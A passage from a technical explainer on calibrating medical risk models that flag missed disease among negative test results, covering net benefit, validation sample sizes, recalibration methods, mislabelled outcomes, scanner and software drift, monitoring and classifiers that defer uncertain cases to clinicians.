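A model can be perfectly calibrated among everyone tested but badly miscalibrated among those who tested negative. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 5% pre-test probability of disease, and a model correctly predicts 5% for each of them. They then take a test with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Group | People | Cases predicted at 5% | Actual cases | O:E ratio |
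|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Test positive | 495 | 25 | 400 | 16.2 |
| Test negative | 9,505 | 475 | 100 | 0.21 |

After a negative result, the probability is 1.05%, so a service that still used 5% would overestimate the risk almost fivefold. At a threshold of 1.3%, it would retest all 9,505 people when it should retest none. The errors in the two groups cancel out, so the check on everyone shows no error.

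The formula for post-test probability can correct this if the test works equally well in everyone, but often it doesn't. Suppose the 80% is an average of 95% sensitivity in half the people and 65% in the other half. After a negative result, the probability is 0.27% in the first half and 1.8% in the second. The second half should have a retest, but a calculation using the average sensitivity gives everyone 1.05%. The service therefore has to check the final probabilities on people who tested negative, and ideally on those for whom it suspects the test works badly.

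When a classifier gives the first result and also flags its own doubtful results, leaving out the positives does not change the low end of the calibration curve. If the classifier counts every score below 0.5 as negative, everyone who scores 0.02 is a negative, so the disease rate at that score stays the same. The O:E ratio and calibration slope calculated across everyone can still mislead about the negatives, because most people with the disease are among the positives.

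### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether a model improves decisions. Net benefit does so by counting the missed cases that a model flags and subtracting a penalty for unnecessary flags:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of negatives, TP is the number flagged who have the disease, and FP is the number flagged who do not. The threshold t sets the penalty for each false positive. In the earlier worked example, retesting someone with missed disease gained 79 units on average (80% of 100, minus 1 for the retest), and retesting a healthy person lost 1.05. The gain from retesting one missed case therefore offset the loss from about 75 unnecessary retests, which matches the odds of 1 to 75 at the 1.3% threshold. TP counts every missed case that gets a retest, including those the retest fails to find, because the threshold already allows for those failures.

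Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 negatives are wrong, but now the patients differ in risk: 8,000 have a 0.25% probability of disease, 1,500 have 2%, and 500 have 10%. Three models rank the patients identically, with an AUC of 0.83. One gives the correct probabilities, another gives odds six times too low, and the third gives odds six times too high. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 negatives at two thresholds.

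| Policy | Flagged | Missed cases among them | Net benefit at 1.3% | Net benefit at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 2,000 | 80 | 54 | 70 |
| Odds six times too low | 500 | 50 | 44 | 48 |
| Odds six times too high | 10,000 | 100 | −32 | 50 |
| Retest everyone | 10,000 | 100 | −32 | 50 |
| Retest no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a retest threshold of 1.3%, the model with low odds leaves out the patients with a 2% risk. It flags 30 fewer missed cases but avoids 1,470 unnecessary retests, which are worth about 20 missed cases, so the net loss is about 10. The model with high odds is worse than having no model, because it flags everyone. At a threshold of 0.5%, the model with low odds is the harmful one, because retesting everyone would do slightly better.

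Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, found the same pattern in simulations with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit. It could make a model worse than treating everyone or no one if the model overestimated risk at a threshold above the event rate, or underestimated it at a threshold below. The damage was smaller when discrimination was better or the threshold was close to the event rate. A calibration slope above 1 reduced net benefit but never made a model worse than treating everyone or no one. They also note that the British cardiovascular model that selected 206 men per 1,000 was worse than treating no one at thresholds of around 20% and above.

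Moderate calibration rules out this kind of harm. If a share r of the patients with a stated probability r have the disease, each flag adds r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) on average, which simplifies to (r − t)/(1 − t). This is zero or positive for patients at or above the threshold t and negative for those below it, so flagging only the patients at or above the threshold is at least as good as flagging no one or flagging everyone. Van Calster and colleagues prove this result and point out that weak calibration does not guarantee it.

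A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t, with lines for retesting everyone and no one. It helps when people disagree about the harm of a false alarm, because a model with the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold is a good choice whoever is right. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, and the model beat both default policies throughout that range. A decision curve for a flagging model would cover much lower thresholds, perhaps 0.5% to 10%, and the calibration check has to cover the same range. In the psychiatric study, observed rates matched predictions well between 0 and 3%, but the practice's chosen trade-off implied a threshold of about 8%.

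### How many missed cases a check requires

Suppose a hospital checks 500 negatives to which its model gave a probability of 1%, and finds 5 missed cases. The observed rate matches the prediction, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, so the hospital can't tell whether the true rate for these patients is above or below a retest threshold of 1.3%.

The precision of the O:E ratio depends much more on the number of missed cases than on the number of patients. The next table gives the ratio's confidence interval when the hospital finds exactly as many cases as the model predicted.

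| Missed cases found | Negatives checked, at a 1% miss rate | 95% interval for the O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.32 to 2.33 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.61 to 1.54 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.74 to 1.32 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.87 to 1.15 |

Twenty missed cases are enough to detect a fivefold calibration error, but not to rule out a 50% error. If 1 negative in 471 is wrong, as in the first laboratory test example, finding 100 missed cases requires checking about 47,000 negatives.

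Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, for testing a model on new patients. Van Calster and colleagues suggest 100 events for estimating the calibration intercept and slope and 200 for a smoothed calibration curve, with at least as many patients without the event. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. For a model predicting deterioration in COVID-19 inpatients, 43% of whom deteriorated, they calculated that a study would need 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate, to estimate the slope well. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction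 models* (2025) gives a similar initial figure of 1,056, which rises to 1,181 after allowing for uncertainty about the model's performance.

Those totals don't apply to negatives. For the O:E ratio, Riley and colleagues wanted a confidence interval 0.22 wide, which required 423 patients and 182 events. The standard error of ln(O:E) is roughly the square root of (1 − disease rate) ÷ (number of cases). If 1% of negatives are missed cases, the same precision would require about 316 missed cases among 31,600 negatives. A flagging service may not need that much precision, since a 20% error changes decisions only for patients close to the threshold.

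A calibration curve is harder to estimate than a single ratio. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of 100 patients for a perfectly calibrated model. Where the model predicted 0 to 5%, the curves showed observed rates anywhere from 0 to about 30%. With 949 patients, the curves still varied by 5 to 15 percentage points in most places. That may be tolerable near a threshold of 30%, but 5 points is almost four times the retest threshold of 1.3%. Riley and colleagues advise that the curve should at least be precise around the thresholds that matter for decisions. A random check of negatives finds few cases near the retest threshold. In the example with three risk groups, checking 1,000 negatives would find about 10 missed cases, with only 3 in the 2% group, which is nearest the threshold.

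Repeated records from the same patients can make a study look larger than it is. The psychiatric study included 16,469 predictions, and 343 of them preceded an emergency visit, but those visits involved only 68 patients. Havlik and colleagues accounted for the repeated records in their confidence intervals. They estimated a net benefit of 8.0 per 1,000, with an interval from 1.0 to 19.4.

### What studies report

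*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance that uses the ADNEX example, assesses 32 measures. It recommends that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. It favours "proper" measures, on which no model has a better expected score than one that gives the correct probabilities.

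Accuracy and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, fail this test at most clinical thresholds. In the example with three risk groups, the correct model has an F1 score of 0.08 at a threshold of 1.3%, while the model with odds six times too low has 0.17. Accuracy is 81% for the correct model, 95% for the one with low odds, and 99% for flagging no one. Choosing a model by either measure would therefore leave more patients with missed disease.

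Many studies do not report calibration. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease, found that only 12 of 169 studies assessed it. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies of sepsis after abdominal surgery. The share was higher, at 45%, in the cardiovascular review and in *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, which covers kidney transplants. But only 11 of the 156 transplant reports gave a slope or an intercept, so readers of most of them could not tell the size or direction of the calibration errors.

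In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, models with similar AUCs differed in calibration, as the two British cardiovascular models did. Giving each case extra weight in training, a common practice for rare diseases, can cause miscalibration. *MLP-CKD* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this weighting in a model of advanced kidney dysfunction, which 31% of the patients had. The weighting multiplies the predicted odds by roughly the weight. If developers gave each missed case a weight of 100 because only 1% of negatives are wrong, a patient with a true risk of 1% would get a prediction of about 50%. Chen and colleagues checked calibration with a curve and the Brier score. An O:E ratio would also have shown the size and direction of any overall shift in a single number.

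## Correcting probabilities and keeping them correct

A service can often correct miscalibrated probabilities without retraining the model, by passing its output through a simple formula. The right formula depends on what caused the error. If wrong labels caused it, fitting a formula to the same records makes the probabilities worse.

### Where the errors come from

One cause of miscalibration is overfitting. Developers usually train a classifier by minimising the log loss on the training patients. Once a network classifies nearly all of them correctly, the loss can fall further only if the probabilities move closer to 0 and 100%, which makes them too extreme for new patients. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its log loss on new images got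 worse even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A much smaller network from the 1990s was well calibrated.

For some years afterwards, researchers commonly described deep networks as overconfident, but later results are mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six network designs on photographs and found that the three newest were underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older design (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 against 0.038. Two brain tumour classifiers in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) were also mildly underconfident. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found overconfidence in every general-purpose model it tested on questions about medical images, and larger models were no better.

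One model can be overconfident and another underconfident on the same images. In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), one model averaged 95% confidence on a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays and was right 84% of the time. Another averaged 50% and was right 79% of the time. Developers therefore have to measure whether each model is overconfident or underconfident on each task, particularly among the negatives.

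The other main causes are training data with an artificial share of sick patients, records that list missed cases as healthy, and a change of hospital, scanner or patient population.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

Developers of a model for a rare disease often train it on equal numbers of people with and without the disease, so that the training set has enough cases. The model's probabilities then apply to a population in which half of everyone is ill. The correction is:

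corrected odds = model's odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ training prevalence odds)

Suppose a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease uses such a model. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The prevalence odds were 1 in training and are 1/99 in the hospital, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, or about 0.083. Counting patients gives the same answer. In the training data, 90 sick people scored 0.90 for every 10 healthy people who did. The ratio of healthy to sick people is 99 times as high in the hospital as in training, so the same 90 sick people come with 990 healthy people, and 90 of 1,080 is about 8.3%.

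A raw score of 0.99 from this model means only an even chance of disease. The 1.3% retest threshold from the earlier example corresponds to a raw score of about 0.57.

Some methods for turning scores into probabilities build in the training prevalence. *A nonparametric Bayesian method of translating machine learning scores to probabilities* (Connolly, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) compares a new patient's score with those of known cases and controls, then combines the result with a prior probability taken from the sizes of the two groups. If the groups are the same size, the prior is 50%, and a hospital has to replace it with its own prevalence.

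The correction assumes that sick people have the same distribution of scores in both settings, as do healthy people, and that only the proportion of sick people differs. Suppose the new hospital sees patients earlier, when the disease is less visible, and its sick patients are half as likely to score 0.90. The true probability of disease at that score is then 4.3% instead of 8.3%. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this "manifestation shift" and warns that nobody can correct it without strong assumptions about how the disease differs.

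Flagging models are especially likely to break this assumption. In the first laboratory example, 1% of everyone tested had the disease, but only 0.21% of those who tested negative did. Correcting for the 0.21% prevalence turns a score of 0.90 into a probability of 1.9%, which is high enough for a retest. But if the developers trained the model on all cases, it learned mostly from those the first test had found, and missed cases tend to be less obvious. If missed cases score 0.90 only a third as often as other cases, the true probability is 0.6%, and a retest is not worthwhile. Training the model on people who tested negative avoids the problem, but it requires many known false negatives.

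The correction is also wrong when the model's inputs already explain the difference in prevalence. If a hospital has more disease only because its patients are older, and age is one of the inputs, multiplying the odds counts age twice.

### Recalibrating on patients whose status is known

A service that has checked some of its own results can use them to estimate the correction directly. The results must come from patients whose data the developers did not use for training, and these patients should resemble those the model will assess in future. Each method below fits a function that converts the model's output, usually expressed as log odds, to a new probability.

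| Method | What it fits | Effect on the ranking | With few missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept updating | One number, added to everyone's log odds | None | The most stable, but fails if the sample contains no missed cases |
| Temperature scaling | One number, which divides everyone's log odds | None | Fairly stable, but cannot shift everyone's odds by the same factor |
| Platt scaling | An intercept and a slope | None if the slope is positive | A few unusual patients can distort the slope |
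| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down | Creates ties | Gives many patients a probability of exactly zero |

Intercept updating adjusts the model's constant term so that the predicted total of cases equals the observed total. Like the prevalence correction, it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but it calculates that factor from outcomes. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts damage to the heart's arteries in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. The damage occurred in 2.4% of patients at one hospital and 9.7% at another, and the researchers updated only the intercept. If a hospital finds no missed cases, intercept updating pushes every probability to zero.

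In temperature scaling, the analyst divides the log odds by a number T, the temperature, and usually chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the checked patients. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away. Hekler and colleagues report that temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. For the brain tumour classifiers, a T averaging 0.62 reduced the ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02.

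Those results come from tasks without a rare class to find. Temperature scaling can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't turn the balanced model's 0.90 into 0.083. It also fails when every patient's predicted odds are too low by the same factor. If the odds are five times too low, a temperature of 1.35 correctly raises a prediction of 0.2% to 1%, but it raises a prediction of 5% only to 10%, when the right figure is 21%.

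Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of disease status on the model's output, the same calculation used for the calibration slope and intercept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is a special case with no intercept. Platt scaling can correct both the average and the spread, and it also works on scores that aren't probabilities, such as AISmartDensity's 1.97. But it assumes that log odds rise linearly with the score, and Connolly and colleagues note that it tends to overfit small samples. With 10 missed cases, one or two with very low scores can flatten the slope. In a very small sample, the slope can even be negative, which would reverse the ranking.

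Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The analyst sorts the checked patients by score and labels each one 1 for disease or 0 for no disease. Wherever a group of patients has a higher disease rate than the group with the next-higher scores, the method merges the two and assigns them their combined rate. It repeats this until the rates no longer fall as the score rises. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Hekler and colleagues found that a version of this method consistently outperformed temperature scaling.

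This flexibility is dangerous when outcomes are rare. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 negatives and finds 10 missed cases, the lowest-scoring of which ranks 300th from the bottom. Isotonic regression gives the 299 patients below it a probability of exactly zero. If one of them later mentions a symptom that doubles the odds of disease, that patient's probability stays at zero. If the highest-scoring patient is a missed case, that patient's probability becomes 100%.

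None of these methods helps a missed case that the model ranks near the bottom. For example, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models that moderate online content, temperature scaling reduced the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the order in which items went to human reviewers.

### When missed cases are recorded as healthy

Recalibration treats the recorded disease status as true. For a flagging model, the records are likely to be wrong about the patients the model is meant to find, because a missed case that nobody later discovers looks the same in the database as a healthy patient.

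In the earlier example of 10,000 negatives, 8,000 patients have a 0.25% probability of disease, 1,500 have 2% and 500 have 10%. Suppose the hospital eventually finds 40 of the 100 missed cases, the same proportion in each group, and records the other 60 patients as healthy. A model with perfectly correct probabilities predicts 100 cases, but the records contain 40. An analyst would conclude that the model overstates risk 2.5-fold and lower its probabilities to match. The 2% group then gets a probability of about 0.8%, below the retest threshold, and the 30 missed cases in that group no longer get a retest. A calibration curve for the adjusted model, drawn from the same records, would look almost perfect.

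If the hospital knew that its records captured 40% of missed cases in every group, it could divide the recorded rates by 0.4. It is a bigger problem when the recorded share differs between groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 20 missed cases. The hospital later finds 16 in the first group, whose members usually come back, but only 4 in the second, whose members often go elsewhere. A model trained on these records learns a risk of 1.6% for the first group and 0.4% for the second, and flags only the first. It ranks the first group above the second even though the true risk in both is 2%, and none of the four methods in the table can correct that ranking.

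The extreme case is a model trained on the first test's results. Every missed case enters the training data as an example of a healthy person. If radiologists often overlook faint distortions in dense breasts, training lowers the model's score for them. Recalibrating on the same labels keeps that score low, so the model misses the same kinds of cases as the radiologists.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show how much the labels can change with follow-up in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's mammography program on 115,973 screening examinations from five British services and followed the women for 39 months. Screening found cancer in 876 women. Another 336 were diagnosed before the next screen, and the next screen found cancer in 789 more. Labels from the first screen alone would count 1,125 of the 2,001 women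 with cancer as healthy. The program's sensitivity was 91.3% when only the cancers found at the first screen counted, and 54.1% when the later ones were included.

Longer follow-up introduces the opposite error, because some of those 1,125 cancers started growing only after the first screen. A model calibrated to 39-month outcomes would overstate the chance that an MRI scan today would find cancer. To estimate that chance directly, a programme would have to give a better test to a random sample of women with negative results.

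Retraining a flagging system on its own results can make the labels worse over time. The hospital retests flagged patients, so it finds and records their missed disease. Many unflagged patients with missed disease stay recorded as healthy, and the next model learns to classify similar patients as low risk.

A related problem arises when hospitals label cases differently. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the examples of different grading scales and readers with different experience. According to the paper, there is no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labels differ, and the hospitals may have to relabel some of the data.

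### Groups hidden by the average

If a model understates risk in one group, it flags fewer of that group's missed cases. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have identical true risks: in each, 200 people have a 2% probability of disease, 50 have 10%, and the rest have almost none. Each group therefore contains 9 missed cases. The model gives 1.5 times the true odds in the first group and half the true odds in the second. It predicts 17.7 missed cases overall, close to the true 18. But at a threshold of 1.3%, it flags all 9 in the first group and only 5 in the second, because it gives a probability of 1% to patients in the second group whose true risk is 2%.

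A separate intercept for each group would solve the problem in this example, but real patients belong to many groups at once. Someone may be over 70, have diabetes and attend a hospital with an unusual scanner, and correcting for age can worsen calibration for patients with diabetes.

Multicalibration corrects a model's predictions within overlapping groups of patients. The analyst lists the groups and requires stated risks to match observed disease rates within each one, so that about 2% of patients with a stated risk of 2% have the disease. The procedure starts with the existing model and looks for a group and a range of predicted risk where the average prediction differs from the observed rate by more than a set tolerance. It adjusts the predictions for those patients and repeats the search until no such difference remains. Because different groups get different adjustments, multicalibration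 can change the ranking of patients by risk.

Correcting probabilities for each group and risk range needs far more data than a single correction does. Ten separate groups with five risk ranges each make 50 combinations. At 20 missed cases per combination, the analyst needs 1,000 missed cases, or about 100,000 checked negatives if 1% are wrong. Overlapping groups share patients, which reduces the total, but small groups at low predicted risk remain hard to check. The procedure also relies on the recorded labels, so it cannot help a group whose missed cases nobody finds.

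Even a large test set can contain too few deaths to check a model's calibration in a subgroup. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 operations in US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models on about 34,500 other operations from that year. Women had about 2,600 of these, probably with fewer than 30 deaths. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.34 lower for women than for men, which would mean that the model overstated women's risk relative to men's. But the 95% interval ran from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher, so the test could not establish whether the model's calibration differed between women and men.

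Kelly and colleagues also checked calibration by group. Their program somewhat overstated risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, but mostly at cut-offs outside the range the screening services would use.

### New scanners and new software

The most important group may be the people examined on a particular machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. Its scores ran from 0 to 100.

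| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Cancers below a common cut-off of 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Best cut-off for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers below that cut-off | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

Differences between the women don't explain the lower scores on the Philips machines. Radiologists found cancer at a similar rate on those machines, and the scores were still about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors. According to the manufacturer, most of the program's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Separate cut-offs reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but almost a quarter of the cancers on Philips machines still fell below the cut-off. Blum and colleagues conclude that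 services may have to stop using such a program on some machines. Their figures for the separate cut-offs are probably optimistic, because they chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms.

Software can have as large an effect as hardware. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a British service where using the vendor's standard cut-off would have meant recalling 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. After an upgrade to the mammography machines' software, the recall rate rose about threefold, and the service needed a separate cut-off for each software version.

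*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covered 498 British machines. There were seven models, each running two to seven versions of the control software, and some clinics had their own image-processing settings. A correction for each manufacturer would therefore be too coarse.

A hospital may be able to correct for a new scanner before it knows any patient outcomes. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) found that models ranked patients about equally well on unfamiliar scanners, but the usual cut-off no longer gave the intended balance of sensitivity and specificity. Their method matches the distribution of scores on the new scanner to that on the old one, so a score at the 93rd percentile on the new scanner becomes the score at the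 93rd percentile on the old one. Mammograms from about 250 patients were enough to restore the balance.

This works only if the two scanners serve similar patients. If the new scanner is in a clinic for women at high risk, matching the distributions removes a real difference between the two groups. A flagging service would probably also need more than 250 patients, because only about 17 of 250 would be in the top 7%.

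A correction that improves calibration in one setting can worsen it in another. When Hekler and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a network called EVA and tested it on badly degraded photographs, the correction raised its ECE by 0.034. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a likely reason. Unfamiliar images tend to make networks overconfident, and a model that is underconfident on familiar images is partly protected from this effect. Correcting its underconfidence removes that protection.

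The vendor may also change the flagging model itself. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the program Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among 200 interval cancers, the ones that matter for a flag on negative results, the share was almost unchanged, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. But 23 of them gained the top score and 24 lost it, so a service that flagged top scores would have flagged a quite different group of women. The rise in overall AUC, from 0.908 to 0.928, would not have shown this difference.

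### Monitoring and updating

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google program at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. They had set the cut-offs using images from 2016. After about two weeks, the program was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was still 0.98. The researchers raised the cut-offs, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

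A flagging service can watch its flag rate in the same way, without knowing who has the disease. If it handles 1,000 negatives a week and normally flags 7%, chance alone will move the weekly rate between about 5.4% and 8.6%. A doubling would be obvious within a week, but a rise from 7% to 8% would take much longer to confirm. Calculating the rate separately for each machine and software version makes the cause of a change easier to find. However, a steady flag rate does not prove good calibration. The Transpara update, for example, changed the share of examinations with the top score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

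Detecting a change in calibration requires data on patients' outcomes. Davis and colleagues followed their surgical models through almost 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Their monitoring system continually updated a calibration curve and gave an alert when the errors grew. It then used a statistical test to choose among leaving the model alone, updating the intercept, updating the intercept and slope, and fitting a more flexible curve, preferring the smallest change that worked. The system updated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. It kept the first two calibrated and restored the calibration of the third.

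The updates improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations, than for women. Without updates, calibration got worse for men but stayed stable for women. In later years, the updated model had a larger calibration gap between the sexes than the original model did. A service that updates its model on the whole population therefore has to check calibration in the main groups again afterwards.

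A small update, such as adjusting only the intercept, is often enough to correct a model's probabilities. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care units, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between the earlier and later years of a decade. The model's calibration slope still stayed close to 1 and only the intercept moved, probably because the changes partly cancelled out. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang) found that updating the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model when there were few recent outcomes and the slope was stable. If the relationships between the inputs and the disease have changed substantially, the model needs new coefficients, but *Learning from drops* notes that estimating more of them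 takes more data.

Some services update their models on a fixed schedule. The American College of Surgeons, for example, retrains a model for comparing hospitals every six months. A schedule is simple, but Ma and colleagues found that routine updating could add random variation and that a newer model was not necessarily better. A model can also need updating before the scheduled date. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, leading the hospital to switch it off temporarily.

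A flagging model is harder to keep calibrated than the surgical models were. Davis and colleagues could look up every patient's outcome after 30 days, but interval cancers can take two years or more to appear, and by then the hospital may have replaced the scanner or the software. Ma and colleagues recommend starting any update with a reserved sample of current patients. For a flagging model, that means giving a better test to a random sample of people with negative results, and the sample has to be large because missed cases are rare.

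## Models that hand over their own uncertain cases

A classifier that can abstain, or defer to a clinician, needs a rule for choosing which cases to leave unanswered.

### Weighing an error against an abstention

The standard rule, which Chow published in 1970, is to answer only if the expected loss from answering is lower than the loss from abstaining. Suppose every error has a loss of 1 and every abstention has a loss of c. If a patient has a probability p of disease, the expected loss is p for a negative answer and 1 − p for a positive one. The classifier should answer "negative" if p is below c, answer "positive" if p is above 1 − c, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2, so its classifier abstains when p is between 20% and 80%.

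The band is centred on 50% only because this version treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. In the worked example used for retesting, a missed case costs 100 units, a false alarm 5 and a retest 1. If abstaining costs 1 unit and always leads to the right answer, the model should answer negative only when the probability of disease is below 1%, and positive only when it is above 80%. With realistic costs like these, the lower limit in Chow's rule works as a retest threshold. It is close to the 1.3% threshold from the retesting example, which is slightly higher because a real retest misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

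*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice. The paper instead limits how many cases the classifier may reject and chooses the best cut-offs within those limits. Like allocating a fixed number of MRI appointments, this requires only a good ranking of cases.

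Under a stricter rule, the model answers fewer cases but is more accurate on those it answers. Researchers show this trade-off by plotting the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) gives several points on such a curve for a program that looks for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays.

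| Share of X-rays answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|
| 18% | 0.3% |
| 22% | 0.6% |
| 26% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 1.0% |
| 64% | 4% |

Like accuracy, such a curve can mislead when a disease is rare, because a classifier that labels everyone healthy scores well on it. A service looking for missed disease therefore needs a separate curve for false negatives.

It is unclear from the X-ray figures whether the remaining errors were missed effusions or false alarms. At the most cautious setting, the paper reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 100%, which would mean that every remaining error was a missed effusion. But it also reports an F1 score of 0.998, and the F1 score cannot exceed 0.985 when sensitivity is 97.0%. Either the sensitivity and specificity were swapped, and the errors were false alarms, or the F1 score is for the healthy patients.

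### Learning where the clinician does better

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for abstaining, but passing a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician is more likely than the classifier to get it right. In learning to defer, developers train a system to choose between the classifier's answer and the clinician's.

Liu and colleagues' system begins with 50 networks that differ only in their random starting points. Another network receives their 50 probabilities and two measures of entropy, one of which is zero when all 50 networks give the same diagnosis and highest when they split evenly. That network outputs "disease", "no disease" or "defer", and a weight in the training formula controls how often it defers. Liu and colleagues compared the system with an earlier method that did not use the networks' uncertainty.

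| Task | F1, classifier alone | F1 on cases kept | Deferred, new method | Deferred, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge summaries | 0.74 | 0.88 | 38% | 55% |
| Any of a list of other illnesses, from hospital records | 0.70 | 0.82 | 49% | 54% |
| Pleural effusion, from X-rays | 0.84 | 0.96 | 36% | 69% |
| Collapsed lung, from X-rays | 0.63 | 0.84 | 51% | 75% |

The new method deferred fewer patients in every task, but it still deferred between a third and a half of all patients. Liu and colleagues had no clinicians' diagnoses to learn from, so they gave every deferral the same penalty. Their system therefore learned to defer cases where the classifier does badly, whether or not a clinician would do better. They also balanced the data so that patients with and without each condition were about equally common, which makes the results a poor guide to rare disease.

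*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, an addition to existing diagnostic programs that a hospital cannot retrain. CoDoC learns from the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the patient's true disease status in past cases. It uses these to estimate how often the clinician and the program are right at each score, and it defers to the clinician wherever the clinician does better.

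For a score that the program would call negative, CoDoC's rule amounts to deferring if

λ × (share of diseased patients with that score) × (clinician's sensitivity among them) > (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients with that score) × (clinician's false-positive rate among them)

where λ is the weight on sensitivity compared with specificity. This is the earlier condition for a worthwhile retest with the cost of the retest left out. A small set of past cases contains few diseased patients, so many different cut-offs can fit it equally well. CoDoC smooths the distributions of scores before comparing them, which helped most in an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

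The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In the British programme two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for high specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set for high sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

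With the high-specificity setting, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. At this setting, about 130 of the 414 women with cancer got a negative result, either because the program cleared them without a human reading or because the readers missed the cancer too. Some of those cancers would have started growing only after the screen.

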